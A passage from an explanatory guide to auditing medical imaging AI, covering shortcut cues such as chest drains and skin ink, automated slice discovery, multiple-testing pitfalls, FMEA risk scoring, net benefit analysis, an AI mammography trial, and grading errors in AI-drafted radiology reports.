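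It is uncertain how common the drain cue is. In the ChestX-ray14 labels that Olesen and colleagues reused, fewer than half of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 80% in the earlier study, a discrepancy they note. Subgroup labels can be as unreliable as diagnostic labels, and some of the drain labels came from people without medical training.

Not every model has the problem. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested an earlier version of the Annalise.ai model on 2,557 chest X-ray examinations in which thoracic radiologists had labelled pneumothoraces, drains, fractures and air under the skin. The AUC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 overall, and performance was not meaningfully worse among patients without a drain. Seah and colleagues think the model avoided using drains as a shortcut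 because its training labels covered 124 findings, including drains. As circumstantial evidence, they note that performance dropped most among patients who were not upright, the only group without a training label.

They tested whether they could rule out a drop in AUC of more than 0.05. This suits the question better than the usual test for a significant difference, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. But the margin is generous, since a fall from 0.98 to 0.93 would mean that the model wrongly ranks 7% of pairs of ill and healthy patients instead of 2%. The test images also came from the same sources as the training images, so the result is weak evidence about other hospitals.

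### Changing the image to test a cause

A higher error rate in one group shows only that the errors are correlated with the group. To test whether a feature causes the errors, investigators can change only that feature and run the model again, as they can with an area that a saliency map highlights. Liu and colleagues call this adversarial testing, a term from computer security, although here the aim is to simulate bad conditions rather than to attack the model. Investigators need only enough access to submit new images and read the model's outputs.

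Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affects a melanoma classifier approved for use in Europe. The investigators photographed the same 130 lesions before and after marking them, then cropped the marked photographs so that little but the lesion remained. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

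| Photograph | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| With ink, then cropped | 23 | 3 |

Ink markings on the skin more than tripled the false alarms. Each lesion was compared with and without ink, so differences between patients cannot explain the increase. An ordinary subgroup analysis could not have shown that ink was the cause, because doctors mark the moles that worry them, and those are harder to classify even without ink.

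The results for the cropped images are harder to interpret. If cropping had only undone the effect of the ink, false alarms would have returned to about 17, but they fell to 3. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the picture, and either change may have helped. Investigators can control for such side effects, for instance by cropping the unmarked photographs in the same way.

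Other spurious cues are harder to see. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays could be misled by the letters that mark left and right and by the position of the patient's shoulders. In *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, the cue was image width. All the photographs of diabetic retinopathy came from a collection with images 1,024 pixels wide, and those of the six other classes came from collections with images 512 pixels wide. A rule that used only the width correctly determined whether 11,221 of 11,223 images showed diabetic retinopathy. The models may not have used the width or some trace of it, such as sharpness, but their high scores on that dataset could not show that they had learned to recognize the disease. The investigators rebuilt the dataset and reported the new results next to the old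 ones. Clinicians could not have discovered the problem by reviewing the misclassified photographs, because a shortcut that works on nearly every test image produces hardly any errors.

### Searching for groups automatically

Case review depends on a person noticing a pattern. Slice discovery methods use software to propose groups of cases, or "slices", for people to judge. In 2019, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues tried a simple version, using a standard clustering program to group the pneumothorax cases by the model's internal features. In the cluster with the most errors, 17% of the images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest. This difference would have led a radiologist straight to the problem. However, the same method failed to separate the known subtypes in the arm X-rays.

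*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a procedure that many later studies have built on. A separate network first converts each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike. Domino uses networks trained on images paired with their descriptions, so a picture of a chest drain and the words "chest drain" get similar numbers.

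The software then sorts the cases into clusters that are alike both in appearance and in how the model handled them. It does so by choosing the clusters that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × [P(yᵢ | j) × P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ.

Here i runs over the cases and j over the clusters. P(j) is the share of cases in cluster j, and the other terms are the probabilities, within that cluster, of the case's embedding zᵢ, its reference label yᵢ and the model's answer ŷᵢ. The exponent γ sets how much weight the errors get. When γ is zero, the software groups images by appearance alone. When it is very high, the clusters become the cells of the confusion matrix, which the investigators already have.

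To describe a cluster, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the class average and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. A clinician then has to look at the images and decide whether they share anything medically important.

Such software is hard to evaluate because nobody knows all of a model's real weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore created 1,235 test situations with a known weakness, using everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made some groups rare in the training data, linked others to a spurious cue and gave others wrong labels. Domino found the weak group in 36% of the situations, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but its developers warn that such tools can give a false sense of security. *LADDER* (2024) reports a 50% improvement over its predecessors on medical images and criticises Domino's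 clusters for often having no common theme.

In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) ran a similar test on chest X-rays. They trained models with one of three deliberate flaws, 100 times each, and clustered the test cases using the images, the radiologists' reports, the technical metadata stored with each image, or some combination. The table gives the share of a cluster's ten most typical images that had the planted feature. The comparison column gives the feature's share among all errors, which is what a reviewer would see without clustering.

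| Planted flaw | All errors, no clustering | Clusters from images alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model links tubes and other devices to the absence of pneumothorax | 47% | 57% | 64% (images and metadata) |
| Model saw few side views of enlarged hearts | 30% | 62% | 91% (metadata alone) |
| Wrong training labels for some frontal views | 67% | 67% | 74% (reports and metadata) |

Clustering the images helped a lot with the second flaw, a little with the first and not at all with the third. The 91% is less impressive than it looks because the metadata record the view, so a table of error rates by view would have shown the same flaw. All the clustering figures are also optimistic, because the software produced up to five clusters per run and the researchers reported the one that best matched the flaw they had planted. An auditor who doesn't know the flaw would have to examine every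 cluster.

The study also shows why the last step needs someone with clinical knowledge. For the wrongly labelled frontal views, the word "portable" stood out in the reports. A radiologist would know that portable machines are used for frontal views of patients who can't leave their beds, but a programmer might look for a faulty machine.

Tests on real weaknesses find larger gaps, but the meaning of those gaps is less certain. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used a simplified version of Domino to divide test images into 15 groups. For a model that detects enlarged hearts, accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in the worst. Grouping the images by any of the 20 recorded features, which included age, sex and other diseases, did not produce a group with accuracy that low. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since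 there were more than 22,000 test images.

For a skin cancer model, the worst group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, and the model was right about only 5% of them. It must have flagged at least 680 of the benign lesions as malignant. The method may have created this pattern, because the software grouped lesions partly by the model's own score, and in a dataset with very few cancers, almost any group of high-scoring lesions will consist mostly of false alarms. The groups did tend to share visible traits such as colour and size, which suggests that they were more than sets of lesions given the same prediction. Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that real data have no correct grouping to compare against, and they did not have dermatologists judge the groups.

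The best evidence on whether people draw the right conclusions from clusters comes from outside medicine. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people clusters of everyday photographs in which a model had failed to detect an object. The participants described where they thought the model was weak, and the researchers then measured its accuracy on other photographs that fitted each description. Descriptions based on clusters from Domino or another program identified a real weakness more often than those based on a random selection of errors. But clusters in which most of the photographs fitted the description were no more likely to reveal a real weakness than other clusters, and different people often described the same cluster differently.

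Much of this happens because reviewers see only the errors, not how many similar cases the model classified correctly. Twenty misclassified photographs of stop signs in snow look like a clear pattern, but the model may recognise hundreds of other snowy stop signs correctly. A clinician who finds a convincing cluster therefore has only a suspicion, and still has to label the feature in the remaining cases to test it. None of the medical evaluations above measured how often that check confirms clinicians' suspicions.

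Recorded features and embeddings can both miss what failures have in common. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures often don't follow the features that developers have recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that training encourages networks to ignore details irrelevant to their task, such as small differences in how a machine took the picture. If those details cause errors, clustering on embeddings may fail to group the affected images because the embeddings have discarded what the images share.

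### False alarms in the search itself

The more groups investigators test, the more likely they are to find a difference that isn't real. A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no difference. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Seah and colleagues ran eight tests, so they accepted only results below 0.625%. This makes real differences harder to detect, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to find dangers. The correction also requires a full count of the tests, which nobody can provide when a radiologist looks through a set of errors and considers dozens of features before one stands out.

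Small groups have wide confidence intervals, and the worst of many small groups can show a high error rate even if the model performs equally well on all of them. If a model has a true error rate of 10% everywhere and investigators split the cases at random into 15 groups of 50, the worst group will show an error rate of about 18% on average. A report that gives only the gap between the best and worst groups will therefore exaggerate the differences, and dividing the patients into more and smaller groups will exaggerate them further.

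For these reasons, Liu and colleagues regard subgroup results as a way to identify patients who may be at risk, and advise confirming those results in a sufficiently large sample. The sample has to be new, because the cases that suggested a pattern will always appear to support it. Investigators can set aside part of their test data for this before the review starts.

To test the suspicion about pacemakers, the investigators would write it down and define what counts as a pacemaker before collecting any new scans. Suppose they also decide in advance that six or more errors on 25 new scans with a pacemaker will confirm the suspicion. The chance of seeing that many errors is 3% if the true error rate on such scans is 10%, as for scans in general, and 81% if it is 30%. They should also test new scans without pacemakers from the same source, in case the model's general error rate has changed.

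If 6% of patients have a pacemaker, finding 25 such cases takes about 420 new scans. In the Adelaide audit, six of 400 hips had an abnormal bone or joint, so finding 25 at that rate would take nearly 1,700 hips. Confirming that the detector misses fractures in such hips would take even more hips, because only those with a fracture would count. Searching old reports for the relevant diagnosis saves much of this effort, and it does not bias the result as long as the investigators select the cases without knowing the model's output.

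## Weighing errors by their clinical consequences

Counting and grouping a model's errors shows how often it fails and in which patients, but gives every error the same weight. How much harm an error causes depends on the disease, how the clinic uses the model, what doctors do in response to its output, and whether anyone corrects the error in time.

Doctors usually have time to treat mild diabetic retinopathy if a model misses it one year and finds it the next, whereas a missed brain bleed can kill within hours. The treatment that follows an error matters just as much. Liu and colleagues give the example of skin lesions. Doctors treat many non-infectious lesions with steroid creams, so if a model labels an infection as non-infectious, the patient may be given one, which will often make the infection worse and may make it harder to diagnose later.

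### The model's job in the clinic

The same wrong answer has different consequences depending on who else looks at the scan:

| Model's job | After a miss | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (ordering the reading queue) | A radiologist still reads the scan, but later | Other patients' scans wait longer |
| Second reader | The radiologist's own answer stands | The radiologist looks again and may order a needless test |
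| Sole reader | Nobody else looks at the scan | The patient goes straight to the next test |

Suppose a model misses 20 cancers, and a radiologist who reads the same scans finds 15 of them. Five patients leave with an undetected cancer if the model is the second reader, but all 20 do if it is the only reader. The model's confusion matrix is the same in both cases. The count of five assumes that the radiologist reads as carefully with the model as without it, which investigators can only check once the model is in use.

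### One miss and one false alarm

Missed fractures are the most common diagnostic error in emergency departments, according to Jones, Sharma and colleagues (2020) in *Assessment of a deep-learning system for fracture detection in musculoskeletal radiographs*. The hip fracture detector from Adelaide was meant for such a department. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested it on emergency patients because emergency doctors often start treatment before a radiologist has written a report, and often cannot get a side view or a CT scan immediately.

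A fracture detector might miss a broken hip on the X-ray of an 82-year-old woman who has hip pain after a fall. *Missed hip fractures* (2017), a safety alert from Britain's Royal College of Emergency Medicine, advises doctors to re-examine patients whose X-ray looks normal, checking whether they can raise the leg straight, whether rotating the hip hurts, and whether they can put weight on it. If the doctor still suspects a fracture, a CT or MRI scan can find it, and the detector's error will have delayed her diagnosis by a few hours.

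The outcome is much worse if the doctor trusts the normal result and sends her home. The alert warns against accepting a normal X-ray when pain continues and advises repeating imaging when a patient returns in pain. Someone could still correct the error at each of these points. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite research linking delays in hip fracture care to higher mortality, longer hospital stays and higher costs.

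The hospital's statistics may not show the delay. The REDUCE Study's *REDUCE Orthopaedic Checklist*, written for hip fracture services in England and Wales, sets a target of operating on more than 80% of patients within 36 hours of admission. If the woman goes home, returns three days later and has surgery the next morning, her surgery still falls within the 36 hours because they are counted from admission.

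Now suppose that her hip is intact but the detector reports a fracture. Under the plan for the detector, a positive result leads to admission under the orthopaedic team, with further imaging if necessary. A scan then shows no fracture. She has lost a night's sleep, and the hospital has used a bed and a scan that another patient may have needed. Surgeons could in theory operate on her intact hip, but only if several people missed the detector's error.

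At the rates measured in Adelaide, the detector would have missed about 35 fractures and raised about 35 false alarms among 4,577 hips. If doctors caught four out of five of the missed fractures the same day, seven patients would have gone home with a broken hip. Those seven misses probably matter more than all 35 false alarms.

### Scoping and mapping

The medical algorithmic audit, a framework by Liu and colleagues, includes a systematic way to trace such pathways. Auditors trace them before testing the model, to learn which subgroups are worth labelling, and again after testing, to judge the errors they have found.

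The first step is scoping, in which auditors write down the model's intended use and intended impact. The intended use, which regulators require, states which disease the model is for, in which patients, and who will use it under what supervision. The intended impact is how the hospital hopes care will improve. In the hip fracture audit, the intended impact was faster admission and surgery, less unnecessary imaging, less strain on the emergency department and, eventually, healthier patients.

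Developers usually define a model's intended use, but Liu and colleagues think the hospital is better placed to define its impact. Hospitals can use the same model for different purposes. One that wants to shorten the wait for surgery will worry most about missed cases, while one short of scanners may worry more about false alarms. Scoping also includes naming any outcome so severe that it should never happen. The standard example is surgery on the wrong limb.

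In the second step, mapping, auditors trace how an image gets from the scanner to the model and look for known weaknesses of this model and similar ones. They also map the clinical task around the model. They look for anything earlier in the workflow that makes an error more likely, such as an unusual kind of image, then ask what staff will do with a wrong answer and which existing safeguards might catch it. This takes clinical knowledge that a developer may not have.

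### The risk priority number

Mapping usually reveals more risks than a team can deal with at once. To rank them, Liu and colleagues use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from engineering. A team lists the ways a process could fail and scores each for severity, how often it is likely to happen, and how hard it would be to detect before it does harm. The team then combines the scores, usually by multiplying them, to get the risk priority number.

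The hip fracture audit scored the severity and occurrence of each risk from 1 to 4. Severity ranged from no harm and no need for intervention to possible injury or death and an extreme loss of trust. Occurrence ranged from at most once in six months to several times a day. The audit left out detection because staff could not easily have detected most of the risks in the existing workflow. Nearly all would have received the same detection score, and multiplying every number by the same factor would not have changed their order. At a hospital where a radiologist checks some of the model's answers within minutes and others the next day, detection scores would differ and an audit should include them.

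The number is meant to show which risks need attention first and to provide a baseline for later audits. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not measure safety and that nobody should set a cut-off below which a risk counts as acceptable.

The warning is necessary because, if a team multiplies the two scores, a failure that could kill a patient but occurs at most twice a year scores 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a harmless failure that occurs several times a day. Three times a day is more than 500 times as often as once in six months, but the occurrence score is only four times as high. The scores give an order, like places in a race, so multiplying them does not produce a meaningful quantity.

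Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, make the same objection to the usual version, which multiplies three scores from 1 to 10. A failure with a severity of 3, a probability of 8 and a detection score of 8 gets 192, as does one with a severity of 8, a probability of 3 and a detection score of 8. Raising each severity by one point increases the first result to 256 but the second only to 216.

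Shebl and colleagues also compared FMEA results with incidents that hospital staff had reported. Two hospital teams had analysed the use of the same two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Of 22 relevant incidents reported over three years, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were missed doses, the most common failure in the reports. The teams also gave failures higher severity ratings than staff gave to similar incidents they reported. Incident reports are an imperfect check because staff do not report everything, but a list that omits missed doses has a serious gap.

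Radiotherapy departments often use FMEA, and their studies show how much individual scores vary. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, one person's highest risk priority number was 90 and another's was 420. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, the highest number anyone gave across two professional groups was 300, but the highest average for any failure was 142, so some colleagues must have rated the failure that received the 300 far lower.

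Such differences make fixed cut-offs arbitrary. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026) selected failures with a number of at least 100 for closer study, only to limit the workload. The rater whose highest number was 90 would have selected none. The two physicists who did the initial scoring settled their differences in discussion with the team and kept no formal record of them, so readers cannot tell how much the list depended on who took part.

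Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that averaging the members' scores can lead to different priorities than agreeing on a score by discussion. They lean towards discussion because it reveals disagreements. As in adjudication, it is best to do both and keep the individual scores.

Describing failures concretely also helps reviewers score them more consistently. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (2026), physicists' scores varied less after the group had rewritten vague failures as specific scenarios. For a medical AI, "the detector misses a displaced fracture and the doctor sends the patient home" is much easier to score than "false negative."

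Even so, many hospitals will struggle to find the time. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026), a six-month trial in a children's hospital service, staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight. Lack of time stopped seven of the others.

Failure analysis can replace some of the guesswork with measured error rates. The Adelaide detector missed 5.5% of fractures at the usual prevalence, so a hospital that sees ten hip fractures a week should expect about one miss every two weeks. The team then needs to judge only how severe a miss is and how likely someone is to catch it. Reporting the scores for frequency, severity and detection side by side is also safer than multiplying them.

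Once the risks are ranked, Liu and colleagues list several ways to reduce them. Developers can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its intended use. Hospitals can add human checks, stop using the model for certain patients or withdraw it entirely. In Adelaide, the auditors recommended closer monitoring of false alarms in deformed hips and suggested excluding such hips if new cases confirmed the failure mode. However, excluded patients may receive slower or worse care than everyone else.

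### Net benefit

Net benefit can show which of two models is better when one misses more cancers and the other raises more false alarms, because it puts both errors on one scale. A ranked list of risks does not show this. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, the method behind net benefit comparisons, in 2006 because accuracy measures ignored consequences and full decision analyses were too cumbersome for routine use.

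The method starts by asking the patient or doctor how likely cancer would have to be before they would want a biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* uses the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk were 20% or more. Among five men with a 20% risk, one has cancer and four do not. If the man is undecided at that point, finding one cancer must be worth as much to him as avoiding four unnecessary biopsies.

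In general, let p be the probability of disease at which a person would just be willing to act, B the benefit of acting when the disease is present, and H the harm of acting when it is absent. At that point the expected benefit and harm are equal:

p × B = (1 − p) × H, so H/B = p/(1 − p).

If finding one case counts as 1, each false alarm therefore counts as −p/(1 − p). With TP true positives and FP false positives among n patients,

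net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

Suppose two models each examine 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. Model A misses 20 cancers and raises 30 false alarms, while Model B misses 5 but raises 95 false alarms. A makes 50 errors and B makes 100, so A is more accurate, at 95% against 90%. The table gives their net benefit for several values of p, and that of sending all 1,000 patients for a biopsy.

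| p | False alarms that equal one miss | Model A | Model B | Biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.079 | 0.093 | 0.082 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0 |
| 18.75% | 4.3 | 0.073 | 0.073 | −0.108 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.050 | 0 | −0.800 |

At p = 10%, B is better. It finds 15 more cancers than A but also produces 65 more false alarms, which offset 65/9, or about 7, of those cancers. The net gain is almost 8 cancers per 1,000 patients, or 0.008 per patient. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), a difference of 0.01 is equivalent to one more true positive per 100 people with no additional false alarms.

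At p = 50%, a miss and a false alarm count equally. A is then better, and B is no better than treating no one, which always has a net benefit of 0. Anyone who ranks the models by accuracy weighs the two errors equally, often without realising it. The models tie when one miss counts as much as 65/15, or about 4.3, false alarms.

Models with equal net benefit can have different numbers of true and false positives (*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, 2026), so they are not necessarily interchangeable. Although A and B tie here, A misses four times as many cancers, so investigators should report the counts as well as net benefit.

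The result also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose both models have the same sensitivity and specificity in a screening programme as in the clinic, but only 1% of the people screened have cancer. At p = 10%, A's net benefit is 0.004 and B's is −0.002. B was the better model in the clinic, but using it for screening would do more harm than good. Investigators with an enriched test set should therefore calculate net benefit at the prevalence they expect in practice.

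A and B give fixed yes-or-no answers. If a model estimates a probability instead, investigators set its operating threshold to each value of p in turn and recount the true and false positives. This works only if the estimates are accurate. Many image classifiers give scores that are not probabilities, which is why the hip fracture detector needed a far lower threshold at Stanford. Investigators have to convert such scores to probabilities first.

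Expected cost, which *Metrics Reloaded* prefers for ordered grades, leads to the same choice between A and B when their answers are fixed. If a miss has a cost of 9 and a false alarm a cost of 1, the expected cost per patient is 0.21 for A and 0.14 for B. The two approaches differ in how they set the threshold. With expected cost, investigators state the costs and then look for the threshold that minimizes the total, as Van Calster and colleagues explain. Inaccurate probability estimates tend to shift that threshold, so it may no longer match the risk at which a doctor would want to act.

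### Choosing the weights

The choice of p is a matter of opinion. *Clinical utility and cost modelling of the phi test to triage referrals*, a study of suspected prostate cancer, describes the weighting as the decision-maker's beliefs about benefit and harm, and presents results for a range of values. Plotting net benefit against p produces a decision curve, from which readers can read the result at the value of p they consider appropriate.

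Existing practice offers some guidance on the range. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture need more imaging after the first X-ray, and that only about a third of those turn out to have a fracture. If doctors order these scans only when they think the risk justifies it, the lowest risk at which they order one can be no higher than this average of about a third. They therefore treat a missed fracture as at least twice as bad as an unnecessary scan. This is only a rough lower limit, because habit and the supply of scanners also influence what doctors order.

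Experts on the same disease can still choose different ranges. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses 5% to 30% for sending a cell sample to an expert or ordering a tissue test, so a missed cancer counts as 19 false alarms at the low end and 2.3 at the high end. *Circulating Thioredoxin 1 as an Adjunct to Mammography for Breast Cancer Detection* uses 1% to 30% for further tests, and at 1% a missed cancer counts as 99 false alarms. Both ranges include 18.75%, and model B is better below that threshold while model A is better above it, so the choice between them would depend on how many false alarms people think a missed cancer should count as.

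Small changes in the weights can reverse the ranking. B ranks higher at p = 15%, and A ranks higher at p = 20%. Either value would look reasonable in a paper, so the temptation to choose weights after seeing the results is strong. Investigators should therefore fix the range, and give reasons for it, before they count the errors, as the study of cell samples did.

Patients also differ in their risk thresholds. Some would want a biopsy at a risk of 2%, while others would rather wait at 20%. A decision curve can accommodate both, but *The continuous net benefit* (2024) points out that the curve assumes people's thresholds are unrelated to how well the model works for them. Suppose women with dense breasts tend to want a biopsy at a lower risk, and the model performs worse for them. The curve would then make the model look too good at low values of p, because it includes the better results from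 other women. Calculating a separate curve for each group would reveal this.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends averaging net benefit over the clinically relevant range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%, instead of every possible threshold. *The continuous net benefit* expresses more doubt about averaging, because a decision may matter little to people with one threshold and a lot to people with another.

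In the simple example, the choice of unit changes which model has the higher average net benefit. Suppose half the patients have a threshold of 10% and half have a threshold of 50%. Averaging the net benefits in the table, which are measured in cancers found, gives 0.063 for A and 0.042 for B. If the unit is false alarms avoided, the values at 10% are nine times as large and those at 50% stay the same, so the averages are 0.37 for A and 0.38 for B. Using the first average means assuming that finding a cancer is equally valuable to both groups, while using the second means assuming that a false alarm is equally harmful to both. Comparing the models at one threshold at a time avoids having to choose between these assumptions.

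### Missed cancers that differ from one another

Net benefit gives every missed cancer the same weight, although some are far more dangerous than others. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much this can matter. It reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI.

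In the AI group, a commercial system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists could also use the system to help find suspicious spots. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The trial compared two ways of organising screening, so it does not show how accurate the model is on its own, or how much of any difference came from the scores, the help with detection or the number of readers.

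Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result by saying that AI reduces the rate by 12%. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it did.

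Gommers and colleagues also broke down the interval cancers by type and size. The totals in the first row follow from the published rates.

| Interval cancers | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 82 | about 93 | −12% |
| Invasive (growing into surrounding tissue) | 75 | 89 | −16% |
| Stage T2 or higher (mostly wider than 2 cm) | 38 | 48 | −21% |
| Not luminal A | 43 | 59 | −27% |

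Luminal A tumours usually grow slowly. The last row covers the other subtypes, which *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) lists as luminal B, triple-negative and HER2-positive. The rows overlap because one tumour can be invasive, large and fast-growing.

The reduction was larger for the more dangerous cancers, which is encouraging. But the numbers are small, and Gommers and colleagues describe this breakdown without testing it statistically. If AI made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 43 to 59 would happen about 14% of the time.

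If a missed cancer in the last row counted three times as much as any other, the weighted total would be 168 with AI and 211 without, a reduction of 20% instead of 12%. The factor of three is invented, and weighting does not strengthen the evidence. The example shows only that a count of misses can understate or overstate a difference in harm. A hospital that wants to use such weights should ask oncologists to set them before anyone sees the breakdown.

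### Cancers that never needed finding

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it may lead to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. After earlier results from the Swedish trial, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that AI-supported screening had found more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that doctors suspect are often harmless. The expert wanted to see the grades and biological subtypes of the detected cancers, because similar proportions in the two groups would have eased concern about overdiagnosis.

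Sensitivity cannot reveal overdiagnosis. A harmless cancer counts as a success if screening finds it, but if screening misses it, nobody ever learns of it and it doesn't count as a miss. Every overdiagnosed cancer therefore raises the measured sensitivity.

The trial's rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If AI had found only 11 more cancers, all of which would otherwise have appeared between screenings, sensitivity would have risen to 77% instead of 80.5%. The other 65 or so may include dangerous tumours found years early and harmless ones, and some may reflect a chance difference between the groups. Later screening rounds could help separate these explanations, because finding dangerous tumours early should leave fewer to find later.

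Net benefit also counts every detection of a harmless cancer as a success. In the example with 1,000 patients, model B found 15 more cancers than model A and had a higher net benefit at p = 10%. Suppose that all of A's cancers were dangerous but 7 of the additional 15 were harmless. Counting those 7 as false alarms reduces B's net benefit to 0.077, the same as A's. Because unnecessary cancer treatment does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy, fewer than seven harmless cancers would cancel B's advantage.

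## Analysing errors in written reports and open-ended diagnoses

A confusion matrix, even one with several classes, needs one answer per case from a fixed set. Models that write radiology reports or suggest possible diagnoses do not give such answers. A report can describe any finding in any words, and it may contain ten correct statements and three wrong ones, so it does not fit in a single cell. In a list of diagnoses, the right disease may come third, and whether that is an error depends on how many of the listed diagnoses a doctor will act on.

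Omissions are the hardest errors to see. If a draft report leaves out a collapsed lung, every sentence in it may still be true, so a reviewer needs the image or another report to notice the omission.

### What labels leave out

Researchers can still build a confusion matrix if they first reduce each text to labels. CheXbert does this for chest X-ray reports by recording which of a fixed set of findings each report mentions. Running it on both the radiologist's report and the model's draft gives a yes-or-no comparison for each finding. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues point out in *GREEN* (2024) that the set is narrow, with only 14 classes.

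The labels also omit most of a report's detail about a finding. If the model puts fluid around the wrong lung, both reports get the label for fluid, and the matrix shows a true positive. The same happens if the model describes a large pneumothorax as small.

In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using 30 sets of draft reports that three chest radiologists had ranked. Comparing CheXbert labels reproduced the radiologists' ranking in 8 of the 30 sets, but in none of the three that tested location or the three that tested measurements. The researchers' own measure reproduced the ranking in all 30, but they wrote the tests to illustrate the principles behind it, so this result is weak evidence in its favour.

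### From text to graded errors

Investigators can instead split both texts into claims and compare them claim by claim. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as the smallest statement that can have a clinical consequence, so "small right and moderate left effusions" contains two claims.

Next, they match claims about the same organ and abnormality, even if the claims contradict each other. If the radiologist wrote "moderate oedema" and the model wrote "no oedema", that counts as one error. Without this rule, it would count as two, a missed finding and an invented statement. Similarly, a misplaced mark on an image can count as both a false positive and a false negative.

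They then assign each difference a type:

| Error type | Radiologist's report | Model's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | Not mentioned | Pneumonia in the right lung |
| Missed finding | Nodule in the left lung | Not mentioned |
| Wrong place | Fluid around the left lung | Fluid around the right lung |
| Wrong severity | Small pneumothorax | Large pneumothorax |
| Wrong comparison | Oedema has improved since the last X-ray | Oedema is unchanged |

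The last step is to grade the possible harm. Baharoon and colleagues give a finding a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it changes treatment but is not urgent, 0.25 if it is only worth recording, and 0 if it is harmless or expected at the patient's age. The weight depends on the patient because calcium in the wall of the aorta, for example, is normal at 75 but may need investigation at 25.

Suppose a 70-year-old man has an X-ray because he is short of breath, and the model's draft contains two errors:

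| Radiologist's report | Model's draft | Error | Weight of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large right pneumothorax | Not mentioned | Missed finding | 1 |
| Moderate fluid around the left lung | Moderate fluid around the left lung | None | 0.5 |
| Mild wear of the spine | Moderate wear of the spine | Wrong severity | 0 |

The man may need a chest drain at once for the missed pneumothorax, but the wrong adjective for his spine will not change his treatment. In a simple case like this, the score is the weight of the correctly reported findings divided by the weight of all findings in the reference, which is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Correcting the description of the spine leaves the score at 0.33, while adding the pneumothorax raises it to 1. Either correction would reduce a plain count of errors from two to one. If the report contained invented findings, their weights would be subtracted from the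 numerator.

Researchers disagree about whether to count normal findings when grading reports. Baharoon and colleagues ignore them because radiologists differ in how many they write down. Corbière and colleagues count those that answer the doctor's question. For example, they record a critical omission if a doctor orders a scan to look for a pulmonary embolism and the draft doesn't say that there is none. Their rule is better for scans meant to rule something out, but it requires the grader to know why the patient had the scan.

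### Measuring agreement with radiologists

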